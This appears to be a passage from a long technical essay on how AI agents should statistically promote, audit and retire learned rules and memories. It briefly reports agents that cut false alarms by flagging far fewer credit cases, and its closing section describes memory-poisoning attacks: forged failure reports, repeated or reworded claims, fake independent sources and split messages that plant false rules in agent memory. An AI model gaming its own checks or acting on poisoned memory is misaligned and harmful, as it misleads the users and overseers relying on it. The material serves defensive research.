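Statisticians usually limit the errors of a collection of tests in one of two ways. The first, familywise control, limits the probability of even one false discovery. Its simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed error equally among the tests. With 1,000 candidates and a total of 5%, each gets 0.005%, and a betting test in the running example needs eight straight failures. *Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research* (2018) says familywise control is typical of confirmatory clinical trials but can greatly reduce power when there are many hypotheses.

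False-discovery-rate control limits the expected false share instead. In the standard version, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the analyst picks the loosest p-value cutoff that keeps the estimated false share within the limit. With 1,000 candidates, for example, a cutoff of 0.001 should let through at most one false pattern on average. If 20 candidates pass, the estimated false share is at most 5%.

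An agent can't use either method directly, because Benjamini–Hochberg needs all the results at once and Bonferroni needs the number of tests in advance. ZayxShawn points out that an open-ended run has no such number. *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (2016) observes that science as a whole has the same problem, because researchers keep testing new hypotheses at a fixed significance level.

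*Online multiple hypothesis testing* (Robertson, Wason and Ramdas, 2022) reviews methods that decide on each hypothesis as it arrives. Alpha-spending gives each new test a share of a fixed error budget, and the shares shrink fast enough that their sum never exceeds the budget. This controls the familywise error, but the chance of detecting a real pattern falls toward zero as more hypotheses arrive. Alpha-investing also deducts from the budget for each test but adds some back after each discovery. This works because when there are more discoveries in total, a few more can be false without raising the proportion that are false.

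The review applied several methods to 172,328 tests from a database of mice with disabled genes. Each test checked whether disabling a gene had affected a trait.

| Method | What it limits | Discoveries |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | Error of each test | 35,575 |
| Benjamini–Hochberg, all tests at once | Expected false share | 12,907 |
| SAFFRON, online | Expected false share | 14,268 |
| LORD++, online | Expected false share | 8,517 |
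| Alpha-spending, online | Chance of any false discovery | 795 |

LORD++ and SAFFRON are refinements of alpha-investing, and SAFFRON also adapts to the share of hypotheses that seem to be real. Nobody knows which of the discoveries are correct, and the guarantees on the share of false discoveries require independent tests, which these were not. In simulations with known answers, alpha-spending found fewer than 20% of the real effects. With uncorrected testing, up to 65% of discoveries were false, and this share was highest when only 1% of the hypotheses were real.

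In *Online control of the familywise error rate* (2019), Tian and Ramdas developed familywise methods that handle endless streams of tests and find more real effects than simple alpha-spending. For short streams, methods that control the false share may have no advantage over familywise ones. Robertson and colleagues applied both kinds to seven treatments from a prostate cancer trial. Of the methods that control the false share, LORD++ accepted no treatments and SAFFRON accepted two, while alpha-spending accepted one. An agent that considers only a few candidate rules a month is in a similar position.

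Alpha-investing can also cause two problems for an agent. After many easy discoveries, the agent has a large budget, so it may accept a burst of false rules while the share of false rules over its whole history still looks acceptable. After a long run of false suspicions, it may have so little budget left that it misses nearly every true rule. One remedy is to give old discoveries less weight. The false share also counts all rules equally, although one false rule about payments could do more harm than twenty about formatting, so some versions give important tests extra weight.

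### Dividing the budget over a run

Sengupta chose familywise control for changes to an agent's software, building on a system that treats every accepted change as irreversible. That system gives the kth change a share of the error budget proportional to 1/k. These shares would eventually exceed any budget, so the designer has to fix the number of tests in advance. Sengupta instead gives the kth formal test the error level

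δₖ = δ₀/(3.39 × k × ln²(k + 1)),

where δ₀ is the total budget. The constant 3.39 makes the levels add up to exactly δ₀ over an endless stream. With a total of 5%, the first candidate gets 3.1%, the tenth 0.026% and the hundredth 0.0007%. If the coding agent ran its betting test at these levels, it would need three straight failures for the first candidate, six for the tenth and nine for the hundredth.

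The familywise guarantee holds because the chance of at least one false acceptance can't exceed the sum of the individual chances. Each test must still be valid on its own. Sengupta leaves open whether this holds when an agent may exploit weaknesses in the test and when each change affects the tasks the agent is later judged on.

The experiments don't show whether the gate helps. With only this gate switched on, an agent solved 36 of 52 programming problems, compared with 29 for a control with every mechanism off. But the gate had accepted no changes, so both runs used the same configuration. The seven-problem difference was luck, and it is larger than the five-problem gain Sengupta reports for the full system with the same model.

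TRUST, the method that Gao and colleagues compared with PACE, limits the expected false share. It counts an accepted change as false if the change lowers the agent's true performance by at least a chosen tolerance. Suppose the software has accepted R changes so far and spends an amount c of its error budget on the next one. It tests that change at the level

α = c × (R + 1).

In the experiments, the budget was 0.30 for 30 rounds, or an equal share of 0.01 per round. The first change therefore needs a wealth of 100 in the betting test, but after four acceptances, the next change needs only 20.

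This works because a bad change accepted at this point is one of at least R + 1 accepted changes, so it adds at most 1/(R + 1) to the false share. The chance of accepting it is at most c × (R + 1), so on average it adds at most c. The amounts c add up to no more than the budget, so the average false share stays within the budget too. The rounds don't have to be independent. A language model can give promising changes a larger share of the budget before the test without weakening the guarantee, though in one comparison this raised the final score only from 43.8% to 44.9%, which is within the noise.

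The proof assumes that reusing the same 200 validation tasks inflates scores by no more than a set allowance. Gao and colleagues give no way to estimate that allowance from data. In one setting, the false share fell from 23% with no allowance to zero with an allowance of 0.03.

The guarantee was loose, since it allowed up to 30% of accepted changes, on average, to lower the agent's score by 10 points or more. In testing, only 2.8% of accepted changes failed to improve the agent, and TRUST accepted about 14% of the changes that would have helped, compared with PACE's 8%. But Gao and colleagues had planted weaknesses in the starting agents, which left large improvements to find and made it easier for a strict method to do well.

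They also tested two familywise methods. One accepted no changes in 30 runs of 30 rounds each, and the other accepted three, although their error budget was a generous 50%. Crude statistical bounds seem to be part of the reason. One of the methods used Hoeffding's bound, which by the standard formula required a new version tested on 40 tasks to lead by 32 percentage points in the first round and 52 in the last. At the same first-round error level, a betting test like PACE's would accept a new version after six straight wins, which is a lead of only 15 points if the other 34 tasks were ties.

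### When the baseline is wrong

A wrong baseline undermines the SPRT's error levels, just as it does the betting test's. Suppose the agent believes that tests fail 10% of the time with a harmless cache, but the true rate is r. Wald's approximation gives the probability of a false promotion. First find the nonzero h that satisfies

r × 4ʰ + (1 − r) × (2/3)ʰ = 1.

The probability is then

(1 − Aʰ)/(Bʰ − Aʰ),

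where A and B are the lower and upper limits of the test. The table compares the original test with the stricter one. The approximation ignores overshoot, so the true figures are somewhat lower.

| True failure rate with a harmless cache | Promotes with upper limit 18 | Promotes with upper limit 900 |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, as assumed | 5% | 0.1% |
| 15% | 16% | 1.8% |
| 20% | 33% | 13% |
| 30% | 70% | 65% |

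If the true rate is 20%, the original test makes a false promotion about a third of the time, so it would promote about 326 of the 980 coincidences in the earlier example instead of 49. The stricter test makes fewer false promotions, but its rate is still about 130 times its target. Raising the upper limit from 18 to 180 makes false promotions ten times rarer when the baseline is right, but only about 1.8 times rarer when the true rate is 20%.

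Methods that control the false share also have this problem. Robertson and colleagues note that if every test's true error is at most, for example, 10% above its stated level, the limit on the false share also rises by 10%. Small mistakes are therefore tolerable, but those in the table are not small.

An agent should therefore put some effort into estimating the baseline failure rate before it raises the threshold. If it has seen 5 failures in 50 runs, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate is nearly 20%. A cautious agent that assumes 20% needs eight straight failures, instead of four, to reach a ratio of 245. After 50 failures in 500 runs, the limit falls to about 12.5%, and the agent no longer needs most of the extra caution.

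A verifier that scores changes too highly does similar damage. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, simulated runs of ten proposed changes, about half of them harmful, with a verifier that overstated every improvement by 25 points. A gate that used the verifier's scores uncorrected accepted at least one harmful change in 2,997 of 3,000 runs, whether it used 5,000 or 80,000 samples per change. A second gate measured the verifier's bias against a trusted reference for each new change and accepted no harmful ones. It accepted only 66% of the good changes with 5,000 samples per change, and needed 20,000 to accept them all. The simulation involved no real agent, and few agents could collect that many graded samples for one rule.

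### Calibrating the threshold in use

An agent can check its threshold by testing its promotion gate on candidate rules that are certainly false, such as "Tests fail when the session starts on an even minute." If the gate promotes a third of them when it should promote at most 5%, the baseline is probably wrong or the observations are not independent.

Wang and Qi (2026), in *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, recommend a related test for gates that use a language model as judge, which is to remove the property the judge is supposed to assess and see whether its score changes. One of their own gates was supposed to penalise training data dominated by a few tasks. In 9 of 37 configurations it gave the same score however unbalanced the data were, and it never reported an error.

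Shadow mode is another way to gather evidence. The software records when a candidate rule would have applied, but doesn't let the rule affect the agent's behaviour. Lonkar suggests shadow mode for agents that can alter records or start processes outside their own software. With the cache rule in shadow mode, there would still be runs where the agent doesn't clear the cache, but they can't show whether clearing it would have prevented their failures.

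The record should include mistakes that nobody complains about. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026) describes agents that adjust a screening step in credit processing. They could see most false alarms but few missed cases, so they reduced false alarms by flagging less. In one setting, they missed an average of 79.7% of the cases they should have flagged. When the software checked each change against past cases with known answers, they missed about 1.9%, as few as an ideal system. An agent that learns from complaints about unnecessary questions could similarly end up asking too few, because users rarely notice when it fails to ask a question it should have asked.

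Audits of promoted rules directly estimate the share that are false, but small audits are imprecise. If an auditor finds two false rules in a random sample of twenty, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 32%. Counting repeated cases as independent makes an audit look more precise than it is. In Wang and Qi's study, a judge wrongly approved four runs, all of the same task. The upper limit on its rate of wrong approvals was about 20% when counted by run, but near 37% when counted by task.

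The auditor should also sample candidates that the agent rejected, since promoted rules alone can't show how many candidates were real. Suppose a random sample of 60 candidates includes 12 real ones. The estimate of π is then 20%, and with a cost ratio of five, the required likelihood ratio falls from 245 to 20, so three straight failures would again be enough.

### Stakes and reversibility

A single threshold for every rule will be too strict for some and too lenient for others. The table applies the cost formula to four cases, with invented but plausible inputs.

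| Candidate rule | Share of such candidates that are real | Cost of a false rule relative to a missed one | Required likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write dates as DD/MM/YYYY, after a user's correction | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Clear the cache first, suggested by an error message | 20% | 5 | 20 |
| Clear the cache first, found by searching logs | 2% | 5 | 245 |
| Stop asking before making payments | 20% | 10,000 | 40,000 |

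Lonkar recommends assigning a risk level to each change before testing it, so that nobody can relax the standard after seeing a tempting result. Riskier changes then face stricter limits, a more restricted trial or human approval.

A false rule does less harm if the agent can easily undo it. Wang and Qi let a change take effect without human approval only if the software has kept the old version and somebody has measured how well the verifier agrees with a trusted reference. They don't offer a universal minimum for that agreement. In their data, the level below which the verifier began to choose worse changes varied with the number of runs behind each decision.

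Their experiments with an airline-booking agent show why it matters to keep a copy of the old prompt. Restoring a saved prompt returned the agent to its original behaviour, apart from ordinary random variation. When a language model had to reconstruct the old prompt without a copy, outcomes differed from the original on 16% of tasks, after accounting for that variation. Even restoring the exact prompt doesn't repair what the agent did while the new one was in force. The new prompts changed the outcome of 17% of tasks, again after accounting for random variation, for better about as often as for worse.

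For the payment rule, no threshold on repetition is enough. If each approval is four times as likely from a user who would approve everything, eight approvals in a row satisfy the formula. But if all eight were for routine payments, they are almost no evidence of whether the user would approve a large transfer to an unverified account. The agent should ask the user which payments the rule covers.

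## How should a rule lose its standing?

The estimate that a false cache rule does five times as much harm as a missed one was based on the false rule lasting 500 runs. If the agent could detect and withdraw it after 50, the rule would waste 100 minutes instead of 1,000, while missing a real rule would still waste 200. The ratio of harms would fall from 5 to 0.5. With 2% of candidates real, the required likelihood ratio would fall from 245 to about 25, and the agent would need three straight failures instead of four to adopt the rule.

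At that threshold, the agent would promote some rules that have only a one-in-three chance of being right. This makes sense only if the agent retires bad rules quickly, so whoever sets the promotion threshold also has to know how retirement will work.

### Vote counters

Some systems use later experience to decide whether to keep a rule. *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent that draws written insights from a set of training tasks. Each insight starts with a count of 2. As a language model reviews more attempts, it can upvote or edit an insight, which adds one to the count, or downvote it, which subtracts one. The software deletes an insight when its count reaches zero.

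ACE, introduced in *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), counts how many times the agent has marked each entry helpful and how many times it has marked it harmful. According to *Many Steps into One*, ACE's released code flags an entry once it has at least one harmful mark and at least as many harmful marks as helpful ones.

*Many Steps into One* studies how such counters behave when the world changes. In its simplified version of both systems, each checked use gives a memory one upvote if the memory was right or one downvote if it was wrong, and ACE's flag retires the memory.

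Neither counter has a ceiling, so a rule that has built up many votes can take a long time to retire after it becomes unreliable. Suppose a rule about how to compile the project works in 95% of its first 200 uses, which leaves it about 180 votes ahead. If the project then changes and the rule starts failing 75% of the time, it loses half a vote per use on average, so an ACE-style counter takes about 360 more uses to retire it.

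If the rule instead starts failing 25% of the time, it still gains votes on average. Even if the change comes before the first use, when the rule has no added votes to lose, an ACE-style counter has a 50% chance of never retiring it. For an ExpeL-style counter, which starts at 2, the chance is 89%. If the change comes later, the chance is at least as high for either counter.

### Why equal votes miss a partial change

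A ceiling on a rule's confidence stops credit from building up. Suppose a rule starts at full confidence and the software tracks how far it falls below that level. This shortfall rises by one point after each failure, falls by one after each success, and never goes below zero because confidence can't exceed the ceiling. The software retires the rule when the shortfall reaches, for example, four points. This is a CUSUM with scores of +1 and −1 in place of log-likelihood ratios.

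*Many Steps into One* proves that every counter of this kind is exactly the CUSUM for one particular change, whether or not its designer had that change in mind. If a rule fails with probability q₀ while it is sound and q₁ once it is stale, the log-likelihood ratios are

ln(q₁/q₀) for a failure and ln((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)) for a success.

These are equal and opposite only when q₁ = 1 − q₀. So for a rule that normally fails 5% of the time, counting votes equally is the ideal way to detect a jump to a 95% failure rate. Few designers would design for a jump that large, since a change to a project often breaks a rule in only some of the cases it covers.

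After the change, the shortfall moves by an average of q₁ − (1 − q₁) = 2q₁ − 1 per use. This rate determines how the detection delay grows as the designer raises the limit to avoid retiring sound rules. Let A be the average number of uses before a sound rule is retired by mistake.

| Failure rate after the change | Average movement of the shortfall | Delay grows roughly as |
|---|---|---|
| Above 50% | Up | ln A |
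| Exactly 50% | None | (ln A)² |
| Below 50%, but higher than before | Down | A power of A, with an exponent below 1 |

If a rule's failure rate rises from 5% to 25%, the shortfall still tends to fall by half a point per use, so the counter retires the stale rule only after an unlucky cluster of failures, just as it would a sound one. The delay grows in proportion to the average time between mistaken retirements raised to the power ln 3/ln 19 ≈ 0.37, where 3 and 19 are the odds of success after and before the change. Making mistaken retirements 1,000 times rarer therefore makes the delay about 13 times longer. With the correct scores, the same reduction adds only about 31 uses to the delay.

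The correct scores are ln(0.25/0.05) ≈ 1.61 for a failure and ln(0.75/0.95) ≈ −0.24 for a success, so one failure should weigh about as much as seven successes. The table compares the two weightings for this change.

| Average uses before a mistaken retirement | Delay with equal votes | Delay with seven to one |
|---|---|---|
| About 160,000 | 232 uses | 41 uses |
| About 3 million | 716 uses | 54 uses |

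The right weight for a failure depends on how often the memory fails before and after it goes stale, so it won't always be seven. If the failure rate rises from 10% to 40%, as in the running example, one failure should count as much as about 3.4 successes. If a memory has never failed before, its first failure is close to decisive. If a stale memory nearly always fails, weighting failures and successes equally is roughly right.

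### Tests on edited facts and code

*Many Steps into One* tested these rules on questions that require following two to four links in a database of facts. A model can follow the links one at a time, or the software can store the answers that a successful chain of reasoning would give and look them up next time. The experiment edited the facts 24 times during each stream of 200,000 questions, so some stored answers became wrong. The software checked a random 10% of the relevant answers.

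The paper's own method first runs a memory in shadow mode, where the model answers each question by reasoning and the software compares the result with the stored answer. A betting test measures whether the memory is more useful than fresh reasoning, counting accuracy and cost. When the test's wealth reaches 20, the software starts using the memory and monitors it with a CUSUM, with scores based on that memory's failure rates. If an edit is announced, the software withdraws the affected memory and starts again.

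These are the results for Qwen3-8B. A stale answer is a wrong answer from memory that was right when the software stored it.

| Method | Accuracy | Stale answers per 10,000 questions | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 37.9% | 0 | 3.26 |
| Memories never retired | 53.4% | 1,290 | 1.45 |
| ExpeL-style counter | 61.3% | 967 | 1.75 |
| ACE-style counter | 61.8% | 946 | 1.86 |
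| Betting test and CUSUM, no edits announced | 65.0% | 70 | 2.52 |
| Betting test and CUSUM, all edits announced | 64.8% | 0 | 2.56 |

Across five open models, the counters gave 7.0 to 13.5 times as many stale answers as the paper's method did when nobody announced the edits. But the counters were only about three points less accurate on Qwen3-8B, and they needed fewer model calls because they used memories without testing them first. A benchmark that reports only accuracy would not show most of the difference in stale answers.

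The researchers replayed 156 cases in which a trusted memory had become stale, to compare detection alone. By the end, the ExpeL-style counter had left 50% of the stale memories in use, the ACE-style counter 47%, and the CUSUM 2%. With each delay capped at 10,000 uses, the average delay in retiring a stale memory was about 4,000 uses for the counters and 67 for the CUSUM.

The gap was wider on 521 programming tasks, where each memory was a working program that the software reran when the same task came up. Revised requirements and changes to Python libraries made some programs wrong, and the counters gave 35 to 73 times as many stale answers. Most of these programs had never failed before, so a single failure was strong evidence that a program had become outdated, but it barely changed a counter with a long record of successes.

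A third test favoured leniency. It used real changes to Wikidata between 1992 and 2016, which typically affected only 3.3% of a memory's answers per year. The counters left 84% of stale memories in use, compared with 37% for the CUSUM, but they were 3.5 points more accurate than a version of the paper's method that kept memories after announced edits. A slightly outdated memory was still better than the small models' fresh reasoning. An agent should therefore retire a memory when it becomes worse than the alternative, which may be well after its first error.

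### Rules that change before anyone can trust them

The need to retire rules also limits which ones are worth promoting. If the facts behind a rule have changed, the agent has to form a new rule and test it from the beginning. When the rule covers a situation that rarely comes up, the facts may change again before the test is over.

*Many Steps into One* measures this with the certification load,

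Θ = ν ln(1/δ)/(p × KL).

Here ν is how often a rule's underlying facts change, per task the agent handles. δ is the acceptable probability of trusting a bad rule between one change and the next, and p is the share of uses that the software checks. KL is the average log-likelihood ratio per checked use of a good rule, comparing it with a rule just bad enough to reject.

The formula follows from the length of the test. The agent needs about ln(1/δ)/KL checked uses to trust a good rule. If the situation arises in a share π of tasks, collecting them takes ln(1/δ)/(pπ × KL) tasks. When changes come at random, the probability that the facts have stayed the same for that long is

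e^(−Θ/π).

Suppose a good rule works 95% of the time and a bad one 75%. KL is then 0.144, and with δ = 5% the agent needs about 21 checked uses. If the facts behind each rule change once per 1,000 tasks on average and the software checks every use, Θ is about 0.021.

| Share of tasks in which the situation arises | Tasks needed to test a rule | Share of the time that a tested rule is available |
|---|---|---|
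| 10% | 208 | 81% |
| 1% | 2,080 | 12.5% |
| 0.1% | 20,800 | Practically none |

Checking only one use in ten multiplies the waiting times in the first row by ten, as the second row shows. Lowering δ from 5% to 0.1% makes every test about 2.3 times longer.

The paper proves that, as δ approaches zero, no safe method can do better in the worst case, even if every change is announced. A test that restarts after each change comes close to this limit. For rare situations, the agent should therefore keep the episodes and reason from them each time, or look for a different kind of evidence. The limit applies to methods that judge a rule only by its own checked outcomes, so it doesn't apply to an agent that can read the build script and see why the cache goes stale.

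The results also depend on other conditions, most importantly an exact verifier for each memory, which rules out most user preferences. The theorems about delay assume independent outcomes with one failure rate before the change and another after it. The CUSUM also needs estimates of both rates. All five models had at most about 8 billion parameters, and their memories were stored answers and programs. A standing rule such as "clear the cache first" changes what the agent does, and it is harder to tell which outcomes the rule caused.

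### Instruction files that keep growing

People and agents rarely remove rules one at a time. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, traced 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 code repositories. The average instruction file more than tripled in length over its lifetime. Outside mass rewrites, files gained a net 4.7 instructions per revision. The median file ended with 39 instructions.

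About two-thirds of the instructions that disappeared were lost when somebody removed at least three-quarters of a file at once. The files then grew again. Chakrabarti followed 52 files through their first such rewrite and found that growth rose from 2.8% per revision before it to 4.8% afterwards.

Outside mass rewrites, an instruction became less likely to be deleted as it got older. If people were removing outdated instructions, one would expect the opposite. Chakrabarti suggests that maintainers forget why an instruction is there and leave it alone to be safe. The data can't prove this, since old instructions may also survive because they are useful. But people deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's, and a model in which weak instructions are deleted early fitted the data poorly.

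Chakrabarti had language models repeatedly revise a prompt to meet hidden requirements. Some could attach comments explaining why each instruction was there. Later maintainers could read these comments, but the agent following the prompt could not. After 51 rounds, prompts with comments were 1.4% longer than the reference instructions, and those without were 211.3% longer. Both kinds met 44% of the requirements, while the reference instructions met about 86%. Comments kept the prompts short but did not help the models learn what the prompts should contain.

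A smaller test used instruction files from 11 real repositories. When agents pruned the files with the help of reconstructed comments, the results met 44.2% of the requirements, compared with 37.6% for pruning without comments and 37.5% for the repositories' own rewrites. The unpruned originals met 42.1%, so most of the advantage of using comments came from avoiding bad deletions.

It is less clear how much long instruction files hurt. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four coding agents with and without such files. Developer-written files raised the success rate by 2.4 points on average, which could be chance, and model-written files slightly lowered it. The model-written files also increased costs by 20% on one set of tasks and 23% on the other, partly because the agents followed the instructions in them and did more testing and exploration.

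Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also found no clear effect on success in 288 runs, though the study could have missed a difference of several points. Agents mostly failed because they wrote faulty code, and an instruction file wouldn't have supplied the missing skill. *On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) found the opposite effect on efficiency from Gloaguen and colleagues' study. Agents with an instruction file took 20% less time on average and produced 20% fewer output tokens.

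These three studies compare having a file with not having one, so they don't measure what happens as a file ages. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) tested individual outdated lines, and agents acted on them in two of three cases. One line gave the wrong folder for a piece of code. When a bug report was vague, Claude Haiku used the outdated folder in all 20 runs and Claude Sonnet in 19 of 20. When the report named the faulty function, the figures fell to 4 and 12 runs. A stale rule can therefore be harmless until a task leads the agent to rely on it, and average success rates give little information about that risk.

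### Expiry, demotion and alarms

An expiry date suits a rule whose cause has a known end, such as "use the backup test server this week", and requires no verifier or record of failures. Course slides in UT Austin's *Repository memory* recommend keeping the status of unfinished work in a temporary note and deleting it when the task is done.

Age is a poor guide to when a lasting rule should be retired. *Many Steps into One* gives the example of a memory whose confidence shrinks by 0.1% with every question the system receives. The software retires the memory when its confidence falls below 0.85, which can happen after 163 questions without a use. If the memory applies to 1% of questions, it lasts for only about four uses on average, even if it is never wrong. *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) reports a similar problem in experiments where gradual forgetting kept memory small and retrieval fast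 but substantially lowered task performance. When a lasting rule reaches its expiry date, retesting it works better than deleting it.

Demotion turns a standing rule back into a candidate and keeps the episodes it was based on. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) recommends that, where possible, people be able to inspect and reverse decisions to keep or delete a memory. Demotion makes this easy, because the agent can promote the rule again if the old failures return.

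The agent should also record why it demoted the rule, so that the next consolidation doesn't infer it again from the old episodes. The UT Austin slides propose keeping such reasons in a separate history file that agents search only when they need it. One entry explains why an obvious repair to a build script fails on Windows, so that nobody tries it again. The old episodes can be a reason to test the rule again, but they shouldn't count toward passing that test if they predate a known change.

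When failures are visible, an alarm is the most direct way to retire a rule. It works better when combined with announcements of change. When 80% of the edits in the database experiment were announced, withdrawing memories only after announcements left 125 stale answers per 10,000 questions. Adding the CUSUM alarm reduced this to 13. When half the edits were announced, adding the alarm reduced stale answers from 325 to 28. A coding agent could get similar announcements by linking each rule to the files it depends on, so that the agent retests the cache rule when the build system changes.

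An alarm detects only the kind of change its designer prepared for. In *Trivium*, Chang (2026) built a system with a working model of causes and effects and a CUSUM alarm that reopens the model after a change. In tests where the causal structure changed, the system recovered quickly because it had kept updating its probabilities all along, not because the CUSUM reopened the model. An agent should likewise keep revising its estimate of how well a rule works, without waiting for an alarm.

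### Suspending a rule that hides its own evidence

None of this helps much with rules like "always clear the cache first". Following such a rule prevents the failures that would show whether the agent still needs it, so a CUSUM has nothing to add up.

A real example comes from Khatri's study, in which one project's instruction file warned that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. Claude ran the full suite an average of 3.67 times per task without the warning, 2.44 times with the whole file in its prompt, and 1.67 times when it could look the information up. The comparison covers only a few tasks, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. An agent that runs the full suite less often is also less likely to notice if somebody makes it fast.

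The remedy is to deliberately suspend the rule from time to time. Suppose the coding agent leaves the cache uncleared in a random tenth of its runs and demotes the rule after eight of these runs pass in a row. If the cache is harmless, demotion takes an average of 13 suspended runs, or about 130 runs in total. If the cache still causes failures, eight passes in a row happen by chance once every 146 suspended runs, or about once in 1,460 runs overall. A mistaken demotion is easy to correct, because the failures soon return and the agent can promote the rule again.

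The choice of runs has to be random, or a busy test server could again make a harmless cache look guilty.

When the rule is true, each uncleared run loses a net four minutes, so suspending the rule on a tenth of runs loses an average of 0.4 minutes per run. The agent can start at that rate and suspend the rule less often as uncleared runs keep failing. If the rate stays at a tenth, a false rule would waste about 240 minutes before demotion, compared with 1,000 if it lasted for 500 runs. Ignoring the time lost by suspending true rules, this reduction lowers the likelihood ratio required for promotion from 245 to about 58, which three straight failures just meet.

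Testing one rule at a time can mislead if two rules prevent the same failure. Suppose the agent also has a rule to build every project in a fresh folder, which avoids the old cache. Suspending either rule alone does no harm, so both look useless, but the failures return if the agent drops both. Chakrabarti points out that testing every combination soon becomes impossible, because n rules have 2ⁿ subsets. Suspending each rule independently in 10% of runs would still suspend any given pair together in 1% of runs. A note that both rules exist because of the cache would show the agent which pair to test.

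If suspending a rule in real work is too dangerous, the agent can run the test in a simulation or ask the person responsible whether the reason for the rule still holds. Chakrabarti recommends that a person approve deletions and that safety instructions be exempt from automatic pruning.

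## How attackers manufacture repeated observations

The statistical tests described so far limit how often chance misleads an agent. The betting test keeps the false-promotion probability below 5% as long as each run with a harmless cache has at most a 10% chance of failing. An attacker who can insert failure reports into the agent's records can raise that chance as high as they like, so the 5% limit no longer applies.

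In the running example, three fabricated reports of failures with an uncleared cache raise the likelihood ratio to 64. This exceeds the SPRT's upper limit of 18, so the test promotes "always clear the cache first" to a standing rule. A stricter threshold gives little protection. Raising the limit from 18 to 900 makes false promotion by chance fifty times rarer, but the attacker needs only five reports instead of three. The attacker needs only nine to promote even the hundredth candidate rule under Sengupta's schedule.

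It takes about 3.4 genuine passes to offset one forged failure. If one report in seven is a forged failure, the recorded failure rate for a harmless cache rises from 10% to about 23%, so the betting test is certain to promote the rule eventually. Forgery can also remove good rules. If an agent demotes the cache rule after eight runs in a row pass with the rule suspended, eight forged passes in a row will make it drop a true rule.

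Attackers can rarely edit an agent's memory directly. But agents read web pages, emails and shared documents, and some of that text ends up in memory. In memory poisoning, an attacker feeds the agent content so that it stores something false or harmful and acts on it later.

### Three routes to a false rule

An attacker can repeat one claim many times, make a claim seem to come from several sources, or supply true but unrepresentative cases. Each method defeats different promotion rules.

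| Route | In the running example | Promotion rules it defeats | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many copies of one claim | One invented failure report appears in several files | Counts of reports, and tests that treat every report as independent | Counting each source once |
| Seemingly separate sources that agree | Three accounts blame the cache, and one person runs all three | Counts of distinct sources as well | A trial that the agent runs itself |
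| True but unrepresentative cases | The failures are real, but all come from one unusual machine | Fact-checking and counts of independent events as well | Trials on ordinary cases and near the rule's limits |

Attackers can also fool a gate that judges reports by their wording. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) found that when software infers trust from content, it assigns high trust to injected text that sounds confident.

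### Many copies of one claim

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways text enters an agent's long-term memory. The agent may follow an explicit instruction to save something, or a standing policy of saving whatever seems useful. It may also summarize a long history (compaction) or turn a completed task into a reusable procedure.

They identify nine weaknesses in these channels: two in the models, two in the prompts and five in the surrounding software. For example, models lose track of which source a statement came from, and usually nothing checks a decision to save something before it is carried out. In agents that refine their own procedures, a harmful step can also become more entrenched with use, because the software treats every run without an error as validation.

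One of their six classes of attack relies on repetition. The agent reads the same claim several times, word for word or paraphrased, and the model that compacts the history treats repetition as a sign of importance. The researchers tested all six classes in 3,240 cases on OpenClaw and Nous Research's Hermes, both running on GPT-OSS-120B. The last two columns show how often a stored item influenced a later session.

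| What the agent read | Stored by OpenClaw | Stored by Hermes | Later used by OpenClaw, if stored | Later used by Hermes, if stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An explicit instruction to remember something | 18% | 43% | 44% | 86% |
| An instruction that takes effect after a routine reply from the user | 68% | 76% | 14% | 93% |
| A repeated claim | 45% | 85% | 11% | 70% |
| An invented fact that looks useful | 8% | 65% | 6% | 42% |
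| An invented record of a past success | 32% | 73% | 12% | 35% |
| A task that invites a new procedure | Not applicable | 58% | Not applicable | 62% |

Multiplying the two rates gives the share of cases in which a repeated claim affected a later session, about 5% on OpenClaw and 60% on Hermes. Hermes saves more freely and loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw's agent has to search for an entry.

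The study doesn't compare a repeated claim with the same claim made once, so it can't show how much the repetition contributed. It also doesn't test OpenClaw's nightly promotion gate, because none of the four channels covers that step.

In *Zombie Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) used far more repetition. In one experiment, an agent with a searchable database of 3,000 entries went through 300 rounds of tasks that led it to attacker-controlled pages. It stored about 240 copies of the attacker's text, compared with about 100 for ordinary injection attacks. When the agent later retrieved 50 entries for an unrelated task, about 23 were malicious.

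Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) object in *When Agents Remember Too Much* that this attack needs the agent to store the same text hundreds of times, which simple deduplication would prevent. The objection is fair for the database experiment, but it doesn't apply to a second one, in which the agent kept only its recent history. Three rounds of exposure were enough in that experiment because the stored text caused the agent to renew it before it expired. Even in the database experiment, the copies varied in wording, so removing only exact duplicates might miss many of them. Neither team tested deduplication against this attack.

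In the database experiment, repetition made the attacker's text more likely to be retrieved in searches. The agents had no threshold for promoting repeated observations to rules. Making the agents distil their experience before storing it cut the attack's success rate from about 77% to 15% or less.

### Sources that seem to agree

Fabricated records can change the rule that a model draws from an otherwise genuine history. *MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, 2026) replaced some of an agent's authentic records with fabricated ones that favoured a different action, keeping the history the same length. The agent then answered questions it had previously got right both without memory and with the authentic history. On multiple-choice questions, the fabricated records moved Claude Sonnet 5 to the attacker's answer 19% of the time and Gemini 3.7 Flash 79% of the time, with the other four models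 in between.

The agents in this experiment wrote their memory from whatever history they received. The results therefore show how readily models generalise from invented records, but not how many it would take to pass a gate. The repeated claims in Dash and colleagues' study sometimes came from several sources too, but the results don't separate those cases from repetition within one source.

Li and colleagues ran the closest test of a gate when they tried a review policy on teams of agents. The policy missed most reworded copies of a false claim, and attackers have good reason to reword theirs.

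The records don't have to make the same claim. *MemPoison* (2026) describes attacks that split a harmful message across several plausible records planted at different times. The records do harm only when the agent retrieves them together, so a gate that examines one record at a time could approve them all.

### True cases that invite a bad rule

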